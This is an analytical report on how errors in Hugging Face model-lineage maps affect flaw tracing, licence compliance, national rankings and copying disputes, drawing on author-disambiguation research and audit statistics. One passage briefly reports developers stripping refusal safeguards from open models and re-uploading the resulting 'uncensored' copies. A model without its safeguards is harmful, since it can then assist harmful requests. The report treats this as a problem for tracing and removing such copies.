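*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds a network of 685,139 Hugging Face models from their declared parents, and 43.7% of them fall into one connected group. That group includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which the companies trained separately. It has 24,531 more links than a tree of its size would need, because some models have several parents. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, links a Google image model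 to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Some of the extra links may be mistakes, but even if all of them are correct, two models in the group needn't be related.

### What lumping and splitting do to a network

The best evidence on identity errors comes from networks of co-authors. In *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, Fegley and Torvik (2013) started with about 3.2 million biomedical authors whom software had already told apart. They then deliberately added errors, first by splitting every author whose name appeared in several forms, and then by merging everyone with the same surname and initials.

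The clustering coefficient is the share of cases where two collaborators of the same person have also worked with each other. Splitting raised it slightly, from 0.265 to 0.279, and lumping then cut it to 0.066. An influential earlier study that identified authors by their initials reported the same figure for biomedicine, and concluded that biomedical researchers form much less tightly knit groups than physicists. Some of that difference may come from shared names, which are more common in larger databases.

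Lumping has this effect because it creates new pairs of people who share a collaborator, and hardly any of those pairs have written a paper together. Merging two authors who each have 10 co-authors, for example, creates 100 new pairs. Splitting does less harm because the two halves of a split author usually stay close to each other in the network. Splits were also rarer in this experiment (383,436, against 1,374,465 merges), so the two errors didn't cancel out.

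The number of links can look almost right even when the network's structure is badly wrong. Kim and Diesner, whose study of initials was discussed earlier, also measured how identifying authors by surname and first initial changed each network.

| Papers | Change in number of links | Authors in the largest connected group | Real top ten by papers still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.7% | 0.7% → 49.3% | 0 |
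| Computer science | −0.8% | 10.0% → 47.2% | 2 |
| Nanoscience | −3.7% | 54.4% → 82.1% | 2 |
| *PNAS*, a general science journal | −0.7% | 4.9% → 74.2% | 0 |

The biology network came from a sample of about 5,600 papers and was split into thousands of small groups, so a few false merges could connect many of them. In Fegley and Torvik's much larger network, 95.5% of authors were already connected, and lumping raised that share only to 97.4%. A map of models with many separate families is probably more like the biology sample.

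This affects how to read the audit in Choi's study of transportation research, which calculated that merging all 164 suspected split profiles mentioned earlier would add at most about 123 links to the network's 83,035, or 0.15%. That is reassuring about those cases, but it doesn't cover splits the audit missed. It doesn't cover lumping either, and Choi considers people with common East Asian surnames and no ORCID number the main remaining problem. A 0.15% change in the number of links also doesn't guarantee a small change in the network's structure.

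Splitting matters more where it is common, as it is among programmers, who often contribute code under several names and email addresses. *ALFAA* (2019) corrected such splits in a network of contributors to OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, which raised the 25th percentile of collaborator counts from 113 to 210. *Scale-free collaboration networks* (2018) simulated both errors and found that lumping makes highly connected people look more common, while splitting makes them look rarer. Model maps are likely to contain both errors, since developers re-upload and rename models and also give different models similar names.

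Most of these studies simulate errors or apply a crude rule to every name. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, examined the errors that current software makes. They used 28 combinations of text-recognition software and language models to extract club memberships from scanned social registers, and compared the results with hand-checked networks. When the F1 score for links was above 0.92, most measures of the network were within 8% of the truth on average.

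Even at that level, the number of separate groups was off by 47% on average, because a misspelt name becomes a new person or club with few connections. Estimates of individual clubs' sizes were off by 15%, compared with 4% for the ten largest clubs. This suggests that a map of models could describe the largest families well and still be unreliable about any particular small one. The 0.92 threshold comes from three books with one kind of link, so it isn't a safe standard for models, but it does show that a fairly accurate network can support many kinds of analysis.

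### Which models inherit a flaw

Missing links matter most to someone searching for the descendants of a faulty model. A false link leads to an unnecessary test, while a missing one can leave a faulty model in use. Suppose a faulty model has 10 children and each of them has 10 of its own. If the map contains a random 80% of the links, a search will find about 8 children and 64 grandchildren, or 65% of the 110 descendants. It would find about 41% of the models in the fourth generation.

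Searches for models without safeguards face the same problem. Developers modify open models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests and publish these "uncensored" versions, which other users convert and re-upload. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies two accounts, mradermacher and Triangle104, that repackage such models whether the original came from China or the West. If a repackaged copy doesn't name its parent, a search that starts from the uncensored model will miss the copy, which will stay online after a site removes that model.

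Naming the wrong member of the right family can hide the problem just as well. Suppose a repackaged copy of an uncensored Qwen model lists Alibaba's original as its parent. The map would then show an ordinary compressed copy of Qwen and leave out the uncensored model, so readers would see no sign that anybody had removed the safeguards.

Flaws in datasets are even harder to trace. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data, so a search for models trained on a faulty dataset would miss most of them. In *Towards Standardised AI Documentation*, Donald, Iqbal and colleagues built a graph meant to trace bias from datasets to the models trained on them. Of the 5,000 model cards and 5,000 dataset cards they collected, 79 model cards and 53 dataset cards reported an evaluation of bias. Their software looks for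 bias in the text of the cards, so it can't trace a dataset's bias if the card doesn't mention it.

Even a correct link doesn't prove that a model has inherited a flaw, because later training may have removed it. The map is useful here as a list of models worth testing. Some false links are acceptable for this purpose, but one that adds a family of 500 unrelated models could take up much of a small team's time.

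### Whose licence applies

Answering a licence question often requires knowing a model's exact parent. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, for example, but released the version with 3 billion weights under a licence that rules out commercial use. If a map identified only the Qwen2.5 family, a company could not use the map to check whether it was allowed to sell a product based on one of these models. Any ancestor or dataset may add a condition, so one missing link can make a restricted model look free to use.

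Even when the links are known, licence conditions are often lost between the dataset and the application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues followed 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model trained on it to a GitHub application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three has no declared licence. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases where a model with a definite licence was trained on a dataset without one. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled images, has no declared licence but leads to 243 models and 1,709 applications.

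In the remaining 87,639 chains, all three items have a licence. The researchers checked whether the type of licence on the dataset also appeared on the application. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases, but no type with stronger conditions survived in more than 7%. Share-alike licences, for example, which require anyone who adapts a work to pass on the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7%.

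The loss happens at different stages for different licences.

| Type of licence | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning licences, which often prohibit harmful uses | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft licences, which require modified software to stay open | 0.9% | 39.0% |

StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence that prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 applications that use it and state a licence, 314 have dropped that type of licence.

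Permissive licences also have conditions, mainly that anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and copyright notice. In their earlier audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that the licence text was missing from 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets and 95.8% of permissively labelled models. When a dataset had both the text and a notice, 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model they used. Far more applications, 74.2%, had both the text and a notice for their own licence.

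In the newer audit, the 62.3% and the survival rates are shares of chains, so a few popular models have a large influence on them. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 listed training datasets and is used by 1,656 applications. If every combination counts as a chain, this one model could account for 34,776 of the 232,270 chains, or 15%, and one false entry in its dataset list would make 1,656 chains wrong. The results describe popular, well-documented models, and it isn't clear whether licence handling is better or worse among the 92.9% of models with no declared training data.

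A missing label isn't necessarily a breach, because a licence's conditions may not bind developers who didn't need a licence for the data. Jewitt and colleagues point out that US courts have reached different conclusions about when training on copyrighted works counts as fair use. A licence label can also be false even where every link is correct. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under the permissive MIT licence without the rights holders' agreement. On an accurate map, every model trained on the books would have inherited that false label.

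### Whose models developers build on most

Counts of derived models have become a measure of national influence. Most of the recent counts put China ahead. The Decoder reports a Stanford analysis in which 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts the Chinese share of new derived models at 70% in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen alone accounted for 69%.

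In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta's is about 58,000. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, describes the 151,448 as the number on Hugging Face alone, so the rest may be on other sites.

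All such counts depend on uploaders naming a parent model, so one family could lead only because its users name the parent more often. For example, if Qwen's recorded total is 1.8 times Google's, the true totals would be equal only if Qwen's users were 1.8 times as likely to name the parent.

| Comparison | Recorded | Difference in naming that would erase the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and other parents, September 2025 | 63% and 37% | 1.7 times |
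| Chinese and other parents, February 2026 | 70% and 30% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen and Google, August 2026 | 151,448 and 82,506 | 1.8 times |
| Qwen and Meta, August 2026 | 151,448 and about 58,000 | 2.6 times |

There are certainly enough undocumented models to change the order. Wei and colleagues found a usable parent link for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, leaving 1.8 million without one. Google would need about 69,000 more derived models to match Qwen, which is 4% of the models without a link. Many of those models have no parent, but older models are probably the least likely to have their parent listed, and a lot of them descend from Google's BERT. The count may therefore miss more of Google's derived models than Qwen's.

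Uneven naming of parent models is a weaker explanation for the monthly figures. People who uploaded models in February 2026 mostly had the same tools, whichever parent they chose, and it seems unlikely that those who chose Chinese models were 2.3 times as likely to name them. However, bulk uploads can distort monthly counts more. Lambert and Brand attribute an unusual spike in June 2024 mostly to spam, even though they counted only models with more than five downloads.

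Counting rules also affect the result. Lambert and Brand count a derived model only if its parent is on their list of about 1,500 mainstream models, and they leave out copies converted for use on personal computers. In Hugging Face's count, the third-largest source of derived models is Unsloth, which publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, many of them Qwen models. A model trained from one of these Qwen copies adds to Unsloth's total if the software counts only direct parents, and to Qwen's if the software traces the links back to the original model.

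Tracing a model's lineage further back can also change the country it is attributed to. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained one of Meta's Llama models to imitate its own R1 model and published the result. Models built on that result have a Chinese parent and an American grandparent. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes a chart that labels popular derived models by the location of the organisation behind the base model, so the label for these models depends on whether "base" means the parent or the grandparent.

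Rankings differ between groups of models too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares follow-up models on a public leaderboard. Qwen had 207 follow-ups to Llama's 55 among models with about 3 billion weights, but 33 to Llama's 287 among those with 7 or 8 billion. Llama leads when the two groups are added together, but a map that covered small models better than larger ones could easily put Qwen ahead. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the Chinese share rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Because that is close to half, a small difference in how many links are missing for each side could change which one is ahead.

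*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models researchers use in their papers. In papers that use a single model family, Chinese models make up 60.5% of the open models chosen. With better data, China's lead is smaller than an earlier round of data extraction had suggested, but the conclusion is the same.

More elaborate measures can be more fragile than simple counts. Wei and colleagues score how far a model draws later developers away from its parent. They look at the models that appear in the 90 days after its release and calculate:

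score = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

X is the number of models that derive only from the new model, Z the number that derive only from its parent, and Y the number that derive from both. In an example from Wei and colleagues, X is 3, Y is 1 and Z is 2, so the score is +0.17, meaning the new model is drawing developers away from its parent. If the uploader of one of those three models had named the better-known parent instead, X would be 2 and Z would be 3, and the score would be −0.17. The average across 29,286 models is −0.53, from which Wei and colleagues conclude that most models reinforce existing lines of development. They may well be right, but uploaders who name a famous ancestor instead of the real parent would also lower the average.

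### Who copied whom

In disputes over copying, such as the one over Huawei's Pangu model, false links matter most because they can damage a company's reputation before anybody has checked them. If a link is missing, the accusation remains unproven, but investigators can still look for other evidence.

The risk of a false accusation depends partly on how rare copying is. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 tested pairs of models involves undisclosed copying, and that the test detects 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 pairs, it would flag 95 real cases and 99 false ones, so an accusation based on the test alone would be wrong about half the time. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1%, about 91% of its accusations would be right. A test that is good enough for sorting models into families may therefore not be good enough for accusing someone of copying.

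A true link doesn't prove improper copying either. Two similar models may share a parent, in which case neither copied the other. If one does descend from the other, the licence may have permitted it, provided the developer met conditions such as giving credit.

### What current rules ask about a model's origin

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

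Whether a company crosses that line can depend on which model it modified. Suppose a modification takes 2 × 10²³ operations. If the original model took 5 × 10²³, the share is 40% and the company becomes a provider, but if the original was a larger version that took 10²⁴, the share is only 20% and it doesn't. Where a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which for most models is a third of 10²³ operations.

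The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers includes a documentation form with an entry for the models that a modified model came from. The Act also allows the Commission to fine providers that give it incorrect information. These rules rely on what developers know about their own models and don't set a maximum error rate for maps that outsiders build.

In 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, the model for today's AIBOMs. The agency set no standard of accuracy and asked users to accept occasional errors while the practice was new. It also asked suppliers to distinguish components with no further dependencies from those whose dependencies they don't know. For AI models, that would separate "trained from scratch" from "parent unknown", which an empty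 base_model field can't do.

An AIBOM can also omit facts that are one link away. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) describe how OWASP's generator found the paper for the language model OLMo 2 but listed the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gives 131 megawatt-hours for the version with 7 billion weights. They also scored 26 code-writing models on how much is disclosed about matters such as consent, labour and energy. The average was 1.77 out of 5 when they read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' references.

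When Xu and colleagues counted large changes in disclosure between successive releases, the model cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements. Including the linked documents reversed the trend, with 7 declines and 16 improvements. An auditor who read only the cards would have concluded that developers were becoming more secretive. The linked documents also introduced new errors, because some described the wrong model or version.

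### When errors average out

Many uses of lineage maps need only totals, and there is a good case that totals can remain useful despite many errors. Suppose 70% of new models have Chinese parents, and software gets this wrong for a random 10% of all models. The map would show 66%, with China still clearly ahead. Random mistakes shrink a lead, but they can't reverse it unless more than half of the assignments are wrong.

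Lambert and Brand make a similar argument about their own data. They accept that Hugging Face records are imperfect, but find that other measures of use show the same trends. In January 2026, for instance, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the open-model text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That figure doesn't depend on the base_model field, so unrecorded parent models can't explain it. But it covers only the ten most-used open models each month, and it measures how much models are used rather than how much developers build on them.

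The argument fails when errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 45% of new models have Chinese parents, and the map contains all of those links but misses 40% of the others. It would then show 45 Chinese links for every 33 others, a Chinese share of 58%. Collecting ten times as many models wouldn't help, because the same share of links would still be missing.

Errors in real maps are often unevenly distributed. Kim and Diesner found that misidentified authors disproportionately had Asian surnames, and they criticise studies of network errors for assuming that mistakes occur at random. *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (2017), for example, includes simulations in which every point has the same chance of being missing. Cai and O'Connor compared common simulations of this kind with real extraction errors and found that the simulations didn't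 reproduce even the general direction of the bias. Simulations designed to imitate the real errors mostly got the direction right but exaggerated the bias at least fourfold. So a map that passes a test with random errors may still give wrong answers about particular countries or groups of people.

A count based on Hugging Face also leaves out the models that some developers publish on ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba. This probably makes Qwen's total too low, while missing parents on old BERT models probably make its lead over Google too large. These biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

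## Why benchmark scores overstate the accuracy of a whole database

Most published precision figures for author and inventor databases come from benchmarks, which are small sets of records whose true identities are already known. Evaluators usually check only the links the software made between those records and calculate the share that are correct. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2023) shows that this calculation can make a poor system look almost perfect.

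The researchers used 10,000 artificial records, each with a first name, a surname and a date of birth. A thousand people have two records each and the other 8,000 have one. A deliberately crude program links two records if, for example, they share a surname, a day of birth and a year of birth. Across the whole set, its precision is 52% and its recall is 83%. The researchers then drew 200 records at random, added any other records of the same people, and calculated precision on that sample alone. They repeated this 5,000 times. The precision was above 80% in every sample and 100% in more than half of them.

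### How a small sample hides false matches

Based on the published figures, the program makes about 830 correct links and 770 false ones. A sample of 200 records, plus their duplicates, contains about 240 records. A correct link appears in the sample if either of its two records is drawn. The chance of that is about 4%, so the sample contains roughly 33 correct links. A false link joins two different people and appears only if the sample includes both of them. That chance is about 0.06%, so the sample contains fewer than 0.5 false links on average.

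The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose a benchmark contains a random share f of the people in a database, with all of their records. It keeps a share f of the correct links but only f² of the false ones. If P is the true precision, then on average, roughly:

benchmark precision = P / (P + f × (1 − P))

If true precision were 50%, a benchmark covering 10% of the people would show 91%, and one covering 1% would show 99%. A benchmark that includes everyone with a particular name largely avoids this problem because it keeps the namesakes, but its result then depends on which names the evaluators chose. Either way, a score on labelled data such as S2AND's doesn't measure the error rate of a whole search engine.

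Measured recall is fairly accurate because the benchmark contains every record of each sampled person, so any missing link between those records is still visible. F1 therefore combines inflated precision with fairly accurate recall, which favours programs that merge different people's records. The table applies the formula to two invented programs and a benchmark with 1% of the people.

| | True precision | Recall | True F1 | Benchmark precision | Benchmark F1 |
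|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that lumps | 50% | 95% | 0.66 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| Cautious program | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 99.9% | 0.95 |

Anyone choosing between them on the benchmark would pick the program that gets half its links wrong.

A precision figure also goes out of date as the database grows, even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a database has 99 correct links for every false one and then becomes ten times larger, with the same mix of names and the same software. It will have ten times as many correct links but about a hundred times as many chances for false ones, so its precision will fall from 99% to about 91%.

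### Counting the links that leave the sample

The 2023 paper's solution is to keep the hand-checked people but count every link the database gives them, including links to people outside the sample. Each sampled person's records form a block. For each block, evaluators count the correct links inside it, all predicted links inside it, and the predicted links that leave it for somebody else's records. Precision is then:

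P = sum of (correct links inside / p) ÷ sum of ((predicted links inside + ½ × predicted links leaving) / p)

Here p is proportional to the chance of drawing that person. The factor of one half is needed because each false link joins two people, so evaluators who checked everyone in the database would count it twice.

Suppose one profile combines four papers by one Wei Zhang with two by another. This creates 15 links between papers. Seven are correct, six between the first person's papers and one between the second's, and eight are false, so the true precision is 7/15, or 47%. If the benchmark contains only the first Wei Zhang, the usual calculation counts only the six correct links and gives 100%. The block estimator also counts half of the eight links that leave the block, which gives 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. Adding the second Wei Zhang to the benchmark gives (6 + 1)/(6 + 4 + 1 + 4), or 7/15,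 which is the true precision.

An estimate based on one person can still be misleading. The namesake alone would give 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The estimate becomes reliable only when evaluators combine counts from many people. If they draw papers at random and look up the author, the first Wei Zhang will come up twice as often as the namesake. Dividing each person's counts by their number of papers corrects for this. In three typical draws, two of the first person and one of the namesake, the weighted sums are 3.5 and 7.5, and their ratio is again 7/15.

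Finding all of a person's records is also much more efficient than checking random pairs of records, nearly all of which are obvious non-matches. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* gives the example of a person with 10 records in a database of 1,000,010. Once reviewers have found all ten, they know that 45 pairs match and 10 million don't.

The 2023 paper tested the estimator on a real database of inventors, treating its profiles as correct. The researchers randomly moved some entries into other people's profiles, then tried to measure the resulting errors from samples of inventors.

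| Entries moved | Usual calculation overstates precision by | Block estimator's typical error, 100 inventors | Block estimator's typical error, 400 inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 points | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 10% | 19.5 points | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 36.6 points | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |

A larger sample did not make the usual calculation more accurate, because almost all of its error was bias. The block estimator's errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out over repeated samples, so its average bias was at most 0.4 points.

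The method still needs a fairly large sample. In another simulation, in the 2024 paper, true precision was 91%, and estimates from 200 sampled people had a typical error of 4.7 points, about half the 9-point error from assuming 100% precision without checking any data. The 95% confidence intervals missed the true value too often with 200 people, but were reasonable with 400 or more. The user guide for ER-Evaluation, a software package that implements the method, recommends fully checking around 400 people or other entities.

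### The results for PatentsView

The inventor database tested in 2023 was PatentsView, a public site that groups US patents by inventor. Its methods had nearly perfect precision and recall on benchmarks in a 2021 report. Binette and colleagues drew 100 inventors by picking names from patents at random, and two staff members independently worked out which patents belonged to each inventor. The team also applied its estimators to two older benchmarks.

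| Hand-checked inventors | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inventors, first reviewer | 88% | 95% |
| The same 100, second reviewer | 87% | 96% |
| 95 US inventors, patents to 2010 | 91% | 91% |
| 6,023 Israeli inventors, patents to 1999 | 79% | 94% |

The usual calculation gave a precision of nearly 100% on every benchmark. The new figures are rough because the two reviewers' precision estimates have standard errors of about 3.5 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for the Israeli estimate. The new figures are also calculated over pairs of patents, so a precision of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of inventors have a correct profile.

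A later sample extended the first to 400 inventors. ER-Evaluation's *Source code for er_evaluation.datasets.patentsview* uses it to estimate a precision of 91.3% for the release of 30 December 2021, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The data include only inventors whose surname and first two letters of the first name match somebody in the sample. That shouldn't inflate precision much, because PatentsView uses the same rule for blocking, so it rarely compares people whose names don't match in this way. The difference from the earlier 87–88% is within the margin of error, so it isn't good evidence that PatentsView improved.

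The 2024 paper used the larger sample to track PatentsView's performance across 18 releases from August 2017 to November 2023. Performance dropped before the start of 2021, recovered after a correction, and was mostly stable from 2022. Precision was generally lower than recall, which surprised the researchers because PatentsView's team had been aiming for the opposite. Benchmarks that showed almost perfect precision would have given the team little reason to make the software more cautious.

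The team had changed the software to handle patents added between 2017 and 2021, and this also altered the profiles of inventors with older patents. Binette and colleagues found that, even counting only patents from before August 2017, the average number of patents per inventor had moved outside the range they estimated for the true value. An evaluation of one release may therefore be wrong for the next, even for records that haven't changed.

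More recent accuracy figures are hard to find. The US Patent and Trademark Office now hosts PatentsView, and its *PatentsView releases Q4 2025 data update* (2026) announced data on patents up to the end of 2025. The office's main PatentsView page describes what the algorithms do but includes no error rates.

The estimates from the new samples are probably all somewhat too high. The reviewers started with the profile that PatentsView had built, removed patents that looked wrong, and searched for missing ones under similar names. If they found no errors, they accepted the profile as correct. The two reviewers agreed closely, but they could have made the same mistakes because both started from the same profiles. If they noticed only three quarters of the false links, for example, a measured precision of 88% would correspond to a true figure of 84%. The 2023 paper acknowledges this bias and suggests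 asking inventors to check the results.

Comparing groups of people can bring the original bias back. If evaluators cut the database down to inventors with Asian names before scoring it, they remove any false links between those inventors and everybody else. The 2024 paper instead selects the sampled inventors who belong to the group and keeps all of their links. This way, F1 differed by about 5 points between inventors whose names software classified as Asian or Pacific Islander and other inventors. That isn't a large difference given the uncertainty, and classifying ethnicity by software adds to that uncertainty.

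### Why the choice of measure can reverse a ranking

Even with a perfect sample, evaluators have to decide what to count. Pairwise measures count links between records. For each paper, B-cubed (B³) measures the share of the paper's profile that belongs to the same author (precision) and the share of that author's papers that are in the profile (recall). A stricter approach counts only the profiles that are exactly right.

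These measures can disagree completely. For example, a database might have one author with 100 papers and 50 authors with two papers each. Program X gets the prolific author right but splits every other author's papers into two profiles. Program Y gets everyone right except the prolific author, whose papers it splits into two profiles of 50. Neither program merges different authors, so both have 100% precision on links and on B³.

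| Measure | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of links | 99% | 50% |
| B³ recall, averaged over papers | 75% | 75% |
| B³ recall, averaged over authors | 51% | 99% |
| Authors with an exactly correct profile | 2% | 98% |
| Splitting error | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Program X is much better by the first measure, and program Y by the last three. Y is clearly the better choice for counting researchers, since it would report 52 authors and X would report 101, when the true number is 51. X is better for studying the career of the most prolific author. Even a single measure, B³, has two versions that give different results. Cappelli and colleagues average over papers, while the 2024 PatentsView paper averages over authors.

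Software can score highly on a measure that counts records by matching only the easy ones. PatentsView's *Disambiguation Step 4* describes a company that appears 300 times as "Green Farms Corn Technologies", once with "Greens" and twice with "Technology". Software that groups the 300 identical names and misses the other three records has a recall of 99% by record. By spelling, it has found one of three, or 33%. PatentsView applied both kinds of measure to its November 2018 software. On one set of patent-owning organisations, F1 was 0.991 by the standard measure, which mostly reflected easily matched names, and 0.561 by spelling.

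In PatentsView's inventor data, precision was generally lower than recall for links but generally higher than recall for exactly correct profiles. Both results suggest that the database merges different inventors too often, although the 2024 paper presents them as contrasting findings. Link precision is lower than recall only if the database contains too many links, and profile precision is higher than recall only if it contains fewer profiles than there are real inventors. For example, if a database has 10 profiles for 12 inventors and eight are exactly right, precision is 80% and recall is 67%. The profile estimates are quite uncertain, though, because sampling inventors through randomly chosen patents finds few people with only one or two patents.

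Cappelli and colleagues report lumping and splitting errors separately, which would make such a pattern easier to see. They also combine the two errors into a structural score, which is 1 minus their average. In an invented test with 35 papers by 12 authors, they compare two programs, a cautious one that splits four authors and another that merges two pairs.

| Measure | Program that splits | Program that lumps |
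|---|---|---|
| Pairwise F1 | 0.867 | 0.791 |
| B³ F1 | 0.918 | 0.906 |
| B³ precision | 1.000 | 0.829 |
| Structural score | 0.933 | 0.958 |

The structural score reverses the ranking because it penalizes lumping and splitting equally, although the protocol's stated aim is to avoid lumping. Cappelli and colleagues' overall score gives pairwise F1 a weight of 30%, B³ F1 50% and the structural score 20%. It puts the cautious program ahead by 0.905 to 0.882, but the order changes if the structural score's weight rises to 60%. They therefore recommend checking B³ precision and the lumping error before using the overall score.

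Cappelli and colleagues calculate lumping and splitting for each ambiguous name and then average over names. This stops a few very common names from dominating the result, but it also gives a name shared by 96 researchers no more weight than a name that only one person has. For a database with many Chinese authors, this average could hide much of the lumping and splitting.

### Which methods carry over to AI models

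The methods used for people also work for deciding which uploads are the same model, provided that evaluators define "the same" strictly enough. Having identical weights is an equivalence relation, so two models that match a third also match each other. Evaluators can sample uploads, find all the copies of each and use the block estimator unchanged. Since re-uploads often have new names, reviewers who search only by name would miss many copies and report too high a recall.

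Model families also form separate groups unless a model has several parents. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, connects two unrelated families. A block estimator that required each model to belong to one family would have to ignore one of those connections or merge the families.

Parent links don't form an equivalence relation. If model A is the parent of B, then B isn't the parent of A, and if B is also the parent of C, then A is C's grandparent. Scoring the links as clusters would ignore both distinctions, so a map could score 100% by putting every model in the right family and still have most of the parents wrong.

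Precision is simpler to calculate for parent links because every link has exactly one child. Evaluators can sample children, check all the parents that the map lists for them, and divide the number of correct links by the total, weighting each child's links by the inverse of that child's chance of selection. No link counts twice, so the formula doesn't need the factor of one half. Measuring recall requires a separate search for parents that the map doesn't list.

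Small benchmarks also overstate the accuracy of software that infers parents from weights or outputs. Suppose a program always finds the true parent but also accepts one in every thousand unrelated models. In a test with eight candidates for each model, as in LineageBench, 99.3% of its links would be correct. With 1,000 candidates, 50% would be correct, and with 10,000, only 9%. Software that picks only the best match can't add false links in this way, but it is still more likely to pick the wrong model when there are more candidates.

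The precision of declared links, unlike that of inferred links, should not fall just because Hugging Face gets larger. An uploader who fills in the base_model field usually names one parent, however many other models are on the site, so the number of wrong declarations should grow roughly in line with the number of models. A small random sample of declared links can therefore give a fair estimate of their precision, whereas a test of inferred links has to include candidates from the whole collection.

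Binette and colleagues warn that their cluster-based estimators can also become unreliable when a few clusters, such as model families, are much larger than the rest, especially with small samples that give every cluster the same chance of selection. A sample of 400 model families drawn this way would probably miss Qwen's enormous family, which contains a large share of all the pairs of related models on Hugging Face.

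## How to check a lineage map

Statistics offices routinely check records that software has linked, and auditors of lineage maps can borrow much of their method. At Statistics Canada, according to Binette and colleagues, clerks look at a random sample of record pairs and judge whether each pair refers to the same person or organisation. Two or more clerks may review the same pair, and researchers who use the linked data receive estimates of its errors. Lineage maps need extra steps because their links have directions and types and their sources change from day to day.

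### Before drawing a sample

An auditor should start by saving a dated copy of the map and of the pages and files behind it. Uploaders edit, rename and delete their pages, so without a copy, reviewers may reject a link that was right when the software recorded it. Dates also need to match across sources. Porter compared databases from October 2026 with institutional records last seen in May, so the records couldn't confirm papers published in between. These papers made up about 2% of OpenAlex's unconfirmed attributions and 6% of Dimensions'.

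The auditor also needs a written definition of a correct link. It should specify whether naming the grandparent counts, whether the type of link must match, and whether the parent of a model trained from Unsloth's copy of Qwen is the copy or the original. In the expert check reported in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, accepting evidence of a family instead of requiring a single clear parent raised the share of papers that passed by 51 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of about six points either way.

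Before anyone labels a link, the auditor should test every join between files, because one bad join can make thousands of links wrong in the same way. Comparing names as well as numbers would have caught the mismatched files in HuggingBench. Podstawski's 219 tests on that benchmark's recommendation files take 87 seconds. For lineage maps, the auditor should also check that no model is its own ancestor, that no parent is newer than its child without an explanation, and that every quantized copy has the same architecture as its parent.

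### Sampling links to measure precision

Suppose reviewers check 400 randomly chosen links and find 352 correct, or 88%. *EgoIntent* (2026), which audits the labels of a video benchmark, gives the formula for a Wilson interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct, n is the number checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 352 out of 400, the interval runs from 84.4% to 90.8%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), wrongly gives a margin of error of zero when reviewers find no errors. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, an expert checked 50 labels describing what papers had released and confirmed them all. The familiar formula would give exactly 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

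A simple random sample may contain hardly any links of the rarer kinds. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the links into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Useful strata include:

- type of link, because merges are harder to record correctly than quantized copies;
- popularity, because mistakes about little-used models are less likely to be noticed;
- source of evidence, because a training library, a person typing a name and a comparison of weights go wrong in different ways;
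- uploader, because one person or script may repeat the same mistake.

*FactNet* (2026), a multilingual graph of facts, uses 12 strata defined by language and match type so that languages with a lot of data don't dominate the estimate.

If the auditor samples some strata more heavily than others, the results need reweighting. The table shows an invented map with a million links.

| Stratum | Links in the map | Checked | Correct | Links that each checked link represents |
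|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, popular models | 20,000 | 200 | 192 (96%) | 100 |
| Declared, other models | 880,000 | 100 | 85 (85%) | 8,800 |
| Inferred from weights | 100,000 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 1,000 |

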